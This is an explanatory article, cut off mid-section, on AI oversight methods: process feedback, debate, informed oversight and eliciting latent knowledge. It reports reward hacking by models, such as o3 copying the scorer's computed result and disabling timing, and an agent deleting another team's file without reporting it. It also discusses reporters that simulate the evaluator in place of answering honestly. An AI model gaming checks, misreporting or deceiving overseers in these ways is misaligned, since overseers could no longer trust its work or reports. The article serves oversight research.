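# Process-based feedback and debate as oversight methods, and what knowledge of a model's internal reasoning would add

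## Judging answers, judging steps and judging arguments

Process-based feedback and debate are two methods for supervising AI models on work that people cannot easily check. In process-based feedback, an overseer (the person or system that evaluates a model's work and sets its reward) scores the steps the model takes to reach an answer. In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, who picks the winner. Researchers developed both methods because an answer can look correct but rest on unsound work, and an overseer who sees only the answer cannot tell. In both methods, the overseer reads what the models write but sees none of the computation that produced it. Some researchers argue that both would work better if the overseer knew what goes on inside the network. It is still unclear how far that is true and how much of this knowledge current techniques can supply.

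### Training by reward

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns one text into another by passing numbers through many layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, which nobody sets by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training sets the weights. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This gives the model its broad store of information. Post-training then refines the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a person or program gives it a numerical score (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

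If the task is a sum with a known answer, a few lines of code can score a response by comparing it with that answer. No such check exists for legal advice or a condolence letter, so developers collect human judgements about which responses are better and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. Formally, the reward model is a function R that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, R(x, y) = r. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as the main signal that steers the model in training towards the behaviour people want. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the average of R(x, y) as large as possible, so the actual quality of the responses affects training only through R.

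Outcome feedback is reward that depends only on the final answer or result. Process feedback, which some papers call process supervision, is reward for the individual steps of the work, which the overseer judges without waiting for the result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) drew this contrast for mathematics and warned that outcome feedback may reward a process nobody would approve of. If a response to problem p consists of steps τ₁, …, τₙ, an outcome reward model returns one number for the whole sequence and a process reward model returns n numbers, one per step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines outcome reward models more loosely, as models that may score a complete response for human preference as well as correctness, so the score can depend on more than the final answer.

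### Right answers for bad reasons

Outcome feedback has worked very well in mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding correct final answers took models from poor scores to near-perfect ones on some well-known competitions within a year. They add that a model gets the same reward when it reaches the correct answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors". *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the schoolroom example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the two sixes, an invalid method that happens to produce the right answer.

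Correct answers often come with flawed reasoning, at least in small models. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used another model, Claude, to judge a small mathematics model's reasoning, and estimated that about 26% of its correct answers came with flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) put the share at around 30% and found that it hardly changed as the model's accuracy rose. Larger models also have this problem. Mang and colleagues gave stronger systems 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through bad reasoning, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through bad reasoning. These questions were deliberately chosen to be prone to this problem, so the rates on ordinary problems are presumably lower.

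The oddest cases are the "miracle steps" of the title, where several lines of muddled algebra are followed by the correct expression with no derivation. To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the small model answer with no working and looked at its 64 most likely attempts. These included the right answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems that had produced miracle steps and 63% for those that had produced other unsound solutions. They suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers during pre-training. Allowing 64 attempts makes the test lenient, and it cannot establish that the model reached the answer without the derivation in any particular solution. But the results make it hard to assume that the model got its answer from the derivation it wrote.

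Mang and colleagues count all this as reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward scheme without doing what the overseer wanted. Programming offers clearer cases. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that developers give a model a snapshot of a real software project and a description of a problem, then run hidden tests on its fix and reward the model if the fix passes. Gui built a version of this set-up with every trace of the known fix removed, and nearly every model still searched for it in the project's history, and sometimes across the whole disk. Gui attributes this habit to training environments that did leak the answer.

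That explanation is an inference, since Gui did not observe the training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, came closer to testing it. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring more often, by 32% to 170%. In one task, the model must write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which requires a wrong output, so any program that passes them all is wrong.

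Models don't always exploit a scorer out of ignorance of what people want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast routine for graphics chips (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). o3's program searched the running scorer for the correct result, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. The evaluation offered o3 no actual reward for this, and METR interprets the behaviour as something o3 learned in training and carried over.

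Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. In one scenario, a model that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The low scores show that a highly capable model need not cheat often, at least in ways that this kind of test can catch.

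### One code review, seen three ways

Overseers can check a system's work instead of waiting for its results. Engineers had good reason to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space, although nobody had watched it do so, because they understood the parts and the plan. The research organisation Ought used that example in 2022 to argue for supervising process over outcomes, because many important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, yield no result in time to learn from, and because a capable system can learn to game a measure of results.

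To see what changes for the overseer, suppose a company uses a language model to review changes to its software. A programmer submits code that lets customers download their invoices, and asks the model whether it is safe to ship. Line 41 takes the invoice number that the customer typed and uses it to fetch a file from the company's server. When the customer uses the website, another part of the program first removes everything except digits. The phone app lacks this step, so a customer using it could type the location of some other file and read it. Line 41 is therefore unsafe, but the model answers that the code is safe.

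Under outcome feedback, the overseer runs the company's tests. The tests use only ordinary invoice numbers, so they all pass and the model gets full reward. She could instead wait a few months to see whether anyone breaks in. That would also be outcome feedback, but she would learn of the flaw only after a break-in.

Under process feedback, she reads the review and scores each step. The model has written that the change affects one feature, that only logged-in customers can reach it, that line 41 is harmless because the website strips out everything except digits, and that the code is therefore safe. If she remembers the phone app, she will mark the third step down. Otherwise she will reward it, because what it says about the website is true and seems to settle the matter, and training will make statements like it more likely.

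Debate is a zero-sum game between two copies of the model. One argues that the code is safe, and the other attacks line 41. The first replies that the website strips out everything except digits, and the second answers that requests from the phone app never pass through that part of the program. The judge, who may be a human or a weaker model, now has to settle one factual claim about one line, perhaps by opening a single file, rather than review the whole change. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind hope that if one copy slips in a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, the other will point it out and explain it.

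The overseer still cannot tell from this whether the network represented line 41 as unsafe while processing it. A model that never represented the danger could have written the same review as a model that did, but wrote the reassuring sentence anyway because reassuring reviews had earned reward before. The first model needs more training in security, while the second needs a different reward scheme, and somebody should recheck the reviews it has already approved. The debate transcript doesn't show which model the overseer has either, because each copy argues its side whatever the network represents.

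### Inside the network

The steps of the review are written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, which many papers call the chain of thought. Internal reasoning is the computation inside the network that produces this text, whether or not the text describes that computation. It consists of activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. The activations change with every line of code the model reads, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

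Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reports the internal reasoning that produced the answer. It differs from correctness. The sentence about the website is true, but it is faithful only if that fact helped to produce the verdict. If the network had instead tended towards "safe" because the programmer's comments sounded confident, and the sentence about digits had played no part in the verdict, the overseer would still read the same words.

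Interpretability methods use a network's activations and weights to find out what it represents and how it computes. One of the simplest tools is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. For the code review, they might collect a thousand pieces of code that experts have labelled safe or unsafe, run the model on each, and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h. They then choose a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for unsafe code and negative for safe code. If the sum is positive at line 41, the network probably represents the line as unsafe, regardless of what the model wrote in its review. However, the probe may have picked up something that tends to accompany unsafe code, such as an untidy style. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model's verdict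 may not depend on it.

Shah and colleagues list two ways interpretability could help oversight. It could test whether a model's explanation faithfully represents its internal reasoning, and it could give the overseer information about that reasoning. In 2025 they judged the field too young to have done either. Ought saw interpretability as complementary to process feedback, but held that people need to see inside the network less as they get better at breaking work into small steps that each make sense alone. On that view, a company might do better to split the code review into fifty narrow questions than to build a probe, though someone would still have to think of asking about the phone app.

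### When the model knows more than its overseer

Hidden reasoning would be a smaller worry if overseers could always redo the model's work. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap in capability between models and their overseers widens. They give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A strong player could understand the rules and the position and still be unable to tell whether the move was good.

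Something similar can happen to the reviewer. Suppose the danger in line 41 came from an interaction between two libraries that the model had met in pre-training but she had never heard of. She would not have written a test for it, and every step of the review would look sound to her. Debate would help only if the opposing copy raised the point and she could follow the explanation. METR already reports a mild version of this problem, in which telling a clever optimisation from a cheat often takes specialist knowledge even when a program does the scoring. It expects this to get harder as models improve. Reward cannot discourage an error that the overseer is unable to recognise, and it encourages such an error when the error makes the work look better to her.

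One response is to have another model do the overseeing, but the overseer can have the same problem. Shao and colleagues trained a model to grade mathematical proofs, to serve as the reward model for a second model that writes them. At first they rewarded the grader for matching scores given by human experts. As in the 16/64 example, the grader could be right for the wrong reasons, earning full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing mistakes that were not in the proof. They then added another model to check whether the cited mistakes were real.

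Such difficulties motivate informed oversight, the proposal that an overseer should know everything the model knows that bears on whether its output is good. There are three kinds of evidence on whether this would improve process feedback and debate. Theoretical arguments, including theorems about what a judge can verify in an idealised debate, show what follows from certain assumptions. Controlled experiments test particular methods, usually on tasks where the researchers know the right answer and can therefore tell when an overseer goes wrong. Observations of frontier models, the most capable of their time, cover the systems people use, but outside researchers can seldom see the activations and can almost never repeat the training with one thing changed.

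## The argument that an overseer must know what the model knows

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, described the informed oversight problem in 2016. It arises whenever a system learns from an overseer's scores, whether she scores results, steps or arguments. The training can go wrong even if the overseer is smarter than the system, because the system may know something about its work that she doesn't. "Know" here means only that the information is present in the system and can affect what it produces.

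### Why a smarter overseer can still be fooled

Agent A, the model in training, produces a piece of work y. Overseer B examines it and gives it a reward, B(y). The work also has a true value, U(y), which B cares about but cannot measure directly. Training pushes A towards work with a high B(y), and B hopes this work will have a high U(y) too.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the condition under which this works: B(y) must be an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A. In other words, B's estimate must be as good as any that A could make. B is allowed to make mistakes, provided A cannot predict them. If I stands for everything A knows when it chooses y, one way to write the condition is

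E[B(y) − U(y) | I] = 0 for every y that A could produce,

where E[… | I] is the average that someone who knew I would expect. Given what A knows, expected reward and expected value are then equal, so the work that maximises one also maximises the other. If A can tell that B would overrate some particular y, the two come apart and training favours that y.

Christiano's example is plagiarism. Suppose B wants original pictures, and A has seen ten million existing ones. In this illustration with invented numbers, A's own pictures are usually worth 6 and occasionally 9, while a copy of somebody else's best work looks like a 9 but is worth −10 to B. B knows that one in twenty of the pictures that look like a 9 is a copy, so she scores them all at 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−10) = 8.05. That score is right on average, but A knows which pictures it copied, and for those the score is about 18 points too high.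 Copying earns 8.05 and an ordinary honest effort earns 6, so training makes copying more common. B can mark down everything that looks like a 9, but that also punishes A for its best original work.

Greater intelligence doesn't solve this, because B would have to compare the picture with ten million others, while A only had to pick one. Arbital gives a cleaner case with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. A chooses a secret string that starts with 111, runs it through the function and gives B the result. A knows which string produced the result, but B has no practical way to find out.

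In that case B can ask for the secret string and check it quickly, so she can reward A for providing it. Plagiarism is harder to check because, although the original picture is a short proof of copying, there is no short proof that a picture isn't a copy. The evidence B needs counts against A, so A has no reason to supply it. A comment on the Arbital entry restates the problem as how to elicit the negative arguments. Debate tries to do this by rewarding a second instance of the model for finding them, but that instance would have to know, or be able to find, the picture that the first one copied.

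The obvious remedy is to let B see A's thoughts. If she could watch A select picture 4,811,302, she would know what A knows. Arbital objects that B must then understand something about A's mental architecture. In a neural network, the selection would be an unlabeled pattern in thousands of activations. A complete recording of them would contain the missing fact, but it wouldn't improve B's estimate until she could read it. For this purpose, she only needs to be able to tell whether the picture had a source, not to understand everything the network does.

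### Two attempts to manage without looking inside

B could reward A for explanations as well as for pictures, but Saunders argues in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that A would do better to withhold an explanation that would lower its score. Saunders suggests that B should score each picture using what she learned from all earlier explanations, but not the one that accompanies it, and should reward only explanations that tell her something new. The first time A copies a picture and explains the trick, it earns full reward for both the picture and the explanation. The next time, B recognises the trick and rewards neither. A never gains by withholding an explanation, because each picture is a separate episode and A tries to maximise its reward only in the current one.

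Saunders admits that this makes training harder, since A is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation. A may also be able to perform a trick before it can explain it, and until then B would have no way to detect the problem. Some tricks may never have an explanation that helps B recognise the next case.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* borrows Jeremy Bentham's idea that a punishment should be larger the less certain it is. If B catches copying with probability p, and an undetected copy earns g, copying has a negative expected reward once the penalty exceeds g(1 − p)/p. In the picture example, with p = 0.01 and g = 8.05, the penalty must be about 800. A penalty that large would be enough in theory, but it would make false alarms do serious harm. If the detector wrongly flagged one original in a hundred, honest work would carry the same expected penalty as copying.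 The scheme also does not deter any kind of copying that the detector never catches.

### Google DeepMind's version

Shah and colleagues use informed oversight as a principle for ruling out misalignment, by which they mean an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. They argue that misalignment would be ruled out if the overseer knew everything the system "knew" when it produced its output, and was always correct when she endorsed that output.

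Shah and colleagues define knowledge very broadly. An output has an intrinsic reason if the system could in principle predict the factor behind it, even if it could not describe that factor. For a language model, it is enough that researchers could train a probe to predict the factor from the activations. Shah and colleagues compare this to unconscious biases, which affect what a person does even though the person cannot report them. If a model that assesses loan applications changed its evaluation according to an applicant's protected status, such as race, that would count as something the model knows, whether or not it could mention it.

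The principle does not cover harm whose cause lies outside the system. If a model designs a compound with a destructive property that nothing in the model represents, reading its activations perfectly would not reveal the danger. Shah and colleagues classify such harm as a mistake and leave it to other methods, such as testing and careful deployment.

They also propose a less ambitious target, which they call amplified oversight. The overseer's feedback on an output should be as good as it would be if she understood all the system's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect. Debate is one of the methods they hope will approximate this.

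This version requires an overseer to know the facts and to judge them well, and internal access directly helps only with the first. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI assistant that helped people check facts. The assistant improved accuracy overall, but people relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. More information about what a model thinks can evidently make an overseer less inclined to use her own judgment.

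The principle is also a sufficient condition, so it doesn't follow that every overseer must meet it. A teacher can mark long division without knowing what the pupil is thinking, because she can check each line. Christiano's argument shows that the overseer must know what the model knows in a narrower set of cases, where the model can recognise that the overseer would overrate some work and training can lead the model to produce that work.

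### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought hoped to keep models out of that position by building process-based systems, which split the work into small steps that people understand. Their example is a system that works out whether iron supplements will help a particular person. It first clarifies what kind of supplement and what benefit the person has in mind, then searches for papers. It checks whether each study's participants resembled the person, whether the study was a randomised trial or an analysis pooling several trials, and whether the risk of bias was acceptable. It discards studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none remain, it broadens the question and searches again.

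People can demonstrate and score each of these sub-tasks. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this approach safety by construction. If training doesn't reward the system for outcomes, it gives the system no reason to corrupt the measurement of those outcomes. If each component also does a small job with little hidden computation, it has less room to build up extensive knowledge that its overseers lack.

The argument relies heavily on the components being small. Ought concedes that neural networks always learn from outcomes to some extent, because training adjusts each layer to improve the whole network's performance. A reviewer can know that a component judges a study's risk of bias without knowing how it does so. Decomposition reduces hidden reasoning but leaves some inside every step.

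Ought also worried that process-based systems might not last. Developers can nearly always improve a system on any single measure by training all its parts together for that measure, but this gradually destroys the separate meaning of each part. Image recognition and language processing both began with structured systems and abandoned them for this reason. Stuhlmüller and Byun imagined a process-based system in which one component rejects any change that would make the others harder to understand. A reader replied that the people maintaining such a system would have little reason to include that rule, given the pressure to improve results. Another answered that they might include it, because a system trained only on results may behave badly in conditions that its training did not cover.

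### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a more basic doubt about whether the written steps are the process at all. Suppose a model thinks for five hours, prints a proposed step, and waits for an auditor to score it. The developers hope the printout describes what happened during those five hours, but their training rewards only the printout, and nothing in the method ensures that it does.

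Byrnes criticizes in detail a version of process supervision, associated with Holden Karnofsky, that allows long stretches of hidden thinking. Its essential feature is that no reward depends on what happens after the model acts in the world. Byrnes accepts that this removes one danger. Under outcome feedback, a model that happened to gain money or influence might score better as a result, and training would then reinforce that behavior. This cannot happen if an auditor scores each proposal before anyone carries it out.

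Training still rewards a model for making its proposals look good, so its explanations may become manipulative where the auditor can't check them. Karnofsky replies that overselling a proposal is very different from seizing power, and Byrnes largely agrees. Byrnes is more worried about the goals a model forms during training. Predicting a proposal's consequences helps the model predict whether the auditor will approve it, because the auditor is thinking about them too. The model might come to prefer certain consequences, and training would keep rewarding those preferences as long as they agreed with the auditor's. Training would not correct them until they led to different behaviour, which might be too late.

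Byrnes also thinks the method would be too weak to compete. A model designing an aircraft might propose emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent idea, but the auditor has not spent months on the design. She would have to recognise it as the one useful proposal among perhaps a million that look equally reasonable, because the model is trained only to please her and has no other reason to advance the project. She might have to repeat much of the design work to do so. An auditor would face the same problem with a game move whose merits no human player can see.

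Shah and colleagues partly answer this argument by saying that an overseer can often recognise good work that she would not have produced. A programmer may see that a test covers an important case even if she would never have thought of it. The overseer also needn't detect every trick, because a test that is easy to exploit will often look unhelpful and get a mediocre score anyway. In support, they cite experiments with short-horizon training and overseer approval, though they expect these methods to reduce performance somewhat. Auditors can also use AI assistance, which Byrnes agrees would reduce the problem but not remove it.

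This reply works for tests because an overseer can judge their merits by inspecting them. It can fail when the task is to make an original picture, because a copied one may look just as helpful. Smaller steps are easier to inspect, but Byrnes doubts that a model allowed only a little hidden thinking at a time could do much that is new. If developers allow more hidden thinking to keep the system useful, the overseer again needs to know what the model was thinking.

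### Asking the model

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is difficult to train a model to tell an overseer honestly what it knows. In its example, an AI system controls the machines in a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor inside the system forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the actions if the diamond still appears to be there in the forecast video. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while placing a false image in front of the camera. The forecast video would still show the diamond, but the predictor must in some sense represent the trick, or it could not have forecast what the camera would show.

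To get at this knowledge, the developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it will stay honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that at least two reporters would do well in this training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports that.
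- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and reports that instead.

When the camera shows a false image, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. In the training cases they give identical answers, so their scores can't be used to tell them apart. More careful labelling can at best make the translator tie with the simulator. If people label 1,000 training cases perfectly, both reporters score 1,000. If people make 20 predictable mistakes, the translator scores 980, while the simulator still scores 1,000 because it reproduces the mistakes.

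Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it observes. They show that, in suitable environments, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, which makes rewarding true answers look promising. They then prove that if the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some situation outside it, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally simulates the evaluator.

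Their example resembles the code review. A model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Later it is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. It may report the flaw or report what the engineer would have said, since either behavior would have earned full reward up to that point.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests, because it assumes a training method that favours no agent over another if both perform optimally in training. It shows that a dishonest agent may result, but doesn't estimate how likely this is. Real training does favour some agents over others, and may favour the translator if translating is simpler than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues found that outcome plausible, but they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. Entrants to a prize competition later tried to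 make training favour the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one strategy, which penalises any reporter whose activations help another model predict human behaviour, on the theory that a human simulator must contain a description of human thinking.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training the model under oversight of varying quality, telling it each time how good the oversight is, and then asking in deployment for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. This could draw out knowledge that ordinary training leaves unused. However, no ideal evaluator scored the model during training, so predicting how it will respond to that instruction again requires guessing how training will generalise.

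Another argument is that overseers can sometimes manage with less than full knowledge. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents each course of events as a list of feature strengths and analyzes when human feedback determines the value of events that people do not understand. Translating the model's internal concepts for the human removes the ambiguity, but so does feedback on a varied enough set of events that people do understand. Suppose value is a weighted sum of two features, and people correctly give 5 to an event with strengths (1, 0) and 3 to one with strengths (1, 1). An event with strengths (3, 2) must then have a value of 5 + 2 × 3 = 11, even if nobody could have judged it directly. But if the second feature is hidden tampering, and its strength is zero in every event that people understand, their feedback does not determine the value of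 tampering.

Training on behaviour alone therefore leaves a gap, which may or may not matter in practice. Evidence from inside the network could help close it, because a translator and a simulator must compute their answers differently even when the answers agree. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback but do not offer a method of their own.

### What internal access would add to the scoring of steps

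It matters to an overseer whether the model used a written step, whether something the model left out decided the answer, and whether the model was uncertain about what it wrote, but she can't reliably tell any of this from the text.

The code review calls line 41 harmless because the website strips out everything except digits. An overseer who rewards this sentence wants to strengthen the habit of tracing where an input comes from. But if the network reached its verdict some other way and added the sentence afterwards, the reward would strengthen the habit of adding plausible sentences. A probe can show only that the fact about digits is present, so researchers would have to alter the activations that carry it and see whether the verdict changes. Even then, Shah and colleagues note that networks can contain backup components, which may take over when researchers disable another part, so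 an unchanged verdict does not prove that the fact played no part in it.

The deciding influence may be missing from the written review. Perhaps the programmer's confident comments tipped the network towards "safe". An overseer who suspected this could delete the comments and run the review again without looking inside the network, but she would have to think of it first. Some interpretability methods can suggest influences to test. Dictionary learning, for example, breaks activations down into many recurring patterns without researchers specifying in advance what to look for. If a pattern associated with confident writing were strongly active, and suppressing it changed the verdict, the overseer would have found a reason that no score for the written steps could have addressed. These methods still miss some patterns and misdescribe others, so failing to find a hidden influence would be weak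 evidence that the review had none.

A model may also state a claim without qualification while its activations indicate doubt. Shah and colleagues suggest highlighting the claims in which a model is least confident. Suppose a reliable probe gave the four steps of the review confidence levels of 0.97, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.55. An overseer with time to check only one should check the third, the step about the website, and might then remember the phone app. The probe would measure only the model's confidence, which can be low when a step is right and high when it is wrong. Given what Jain and colleagues found about displayed confidence, it would probably be safer to show her the flag and the relevant code than to show her the model's verdict.

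An overseer could use any of this evidence to decide where to look, or she could build it into the reward. Building it into the reward is riskier because the model would get a higher reward for activations that satisfy the measuring tool, and it might learn to produce them without changing the reasoning she cares about. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model against an interpretability method makes the method untrustworthy for certifying that model afterwards. The same evidence might also help a judge or the opposing side in a debate.

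### Reasons that cannot be put into words

The argument so far has assumed that an overseer could understand what the model knows if she were told. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Christiano considered an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that people cannot understand. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse everything they do not understand and permanently give up many things the system could have done for them.

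An overseer who approves a proposal without knowing the reasons for it, then waits to see how it turns out, is relying on outcome feedback again. This is sometimes acceptable. A program that plays Go can make moves for reasons nobody can state, because the game soon ends and the score is hard to fake. But an accelerator takes years to build, so the feedback would come much later. Under Ought's approach, the overseer would mostly refuse such proposals, and designers would try to build systems that rarely depend on reasons nobody can state.

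How much internal access helps depends on why the model cannot report something. In the loan example, the model may be unable to report that an applicant's race affected its decision, but people have the concept of race and can label examples of it. A probe could use those labels to find where the model represents race, and altering those activations could show whether race affected the decision, which no amount of questioning could reveal.

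A different problem arises if the model relies on a pattern for which people have no concept. Nobody could label examples of it for a probe, and a method that found the pattern without labels would return something nobody could name. Friedl and colleagues set this case aside by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would mean. An overseer might then have every relevant number and still fail Google DeepMind's second requirement, because she could not tell whether to endorse the output.

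She may not need to understand the reason in full, however. Christiano and colleagues observe that people in the vault example would not have to know how the thief fooled the camera. They could reject the plan once they learned that the video did not show what was really in the room. Likewise, people might be unable to follow the accelerator's physics but still able to understand whether the model expects the machine to injure its operators. Internal evidence that answered this second question would let them refuse some dangerous designs without refusing every design they could not follow. It would not show them which of the remaining designs was best.

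## What debate can guarantee in theory

Suppose the argument for the particle accelerator has a million steps. A physicist could check any one of them in a minute, but nobody could check them all. Researchers designed debate for arguments like this. If two models narrow their disagreement to one step, the judge can decide the whole question by checking that step. Computer scientists have proved several versions of this result, but the proofs rest on assumptions that real models and judges may not satisfy.

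### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the original game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Developers might instruct the judge to choose whichever agent said the most useful true thing. People needn't judge every debate, because developers can train a reward model on some human verdicts and use it to judge the rest. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer, which the model should by then be able to defend.

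"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate over where to go on vacation. The proponent says Alaska, and the opponent says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it until the proponent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The opponent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. The agents follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that bears on the choice. An agent that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because the aim is to train agents to open with their best answer.

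Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, each agent does best by telling the truth, since its opponent could expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting. Even if it does, a single transcript may be weak evidence. Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments at OpenAI, said in an interview (Filan 2021) that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered.

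### From answering to arguing

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

To analyse debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a question q and whatever the agents have written, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The agents have unlimited computing power. The range of questions that H can settle then depends on the help it gets:

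| Help for the judge | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One agent offers a solution x | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| An opponent replies with y | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| The agents alternate for polynomially many turns | some x₀, for every x₁, some x₂, and so on, gives H = 1 | PSPACE |

Sudoku illustrates NP, because a completed grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find. The vacation question with one reply belongs in the third row, because the proponent needs a destination that the judge still prefers whatever alternative the opponent names. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues compare the first row to training a model on human answers and the second to reinforcement learning in which people score the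 model's work.

Their main theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof works by repeatedly halving a computation. A computer with limited memory might run for 2ᵐ steps, but its state at any moment has a short description. Suppose the proponent claims that the computer starts in state S and ends in state E, and must also name the state at the midpoint. If the claim about E is false, at least one half of the run must contain an error, whatever midpoint state the proponent names. The opponent picks that half, the proponent names the state at its midpoint, and they continue. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. The original claim is true if there is some midpoint state such that, for each half, there is again some midpoint state, and so on down to correct single steps.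 This has the same form as the last row of the table.

Debate under these rules can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by trying every possible exchange in turn and reusing the same memory each time.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. But the theorem does show that a judge can correctly reward answers to questions far beyond the judge's ability if the debaters play well enough.

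### Nineteen primes

Counting primes shows how a small check can settle a large question. There are 18 primes up to 64. Suppose a dishonest proponent claims there are 19. It must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 19. If it correctly counts 11 between 1 and 32, it must claim 8 between 33 and 64, where there are 7. The opponent challenges the second half, and the proponent must divide that range in the same way.

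| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Claimed number |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 2 |
| 49–52 | 0 | 1 |
| 49–50 | 0 | 1 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 |

After six choices, the proponent is left claiming that 49 is prime. The judge only has to check the additions and notice that 49 is 7 times 7. The proponent could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total, so the opponent could always have chosen a half with a wrong count. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 rounds.

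The opponent's task grows much faster than the judge's. To find which half is false, the opponent has to compute how many primes each half contains. This is easy for numbers up to 64, but for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

### Questioning an earlier copy

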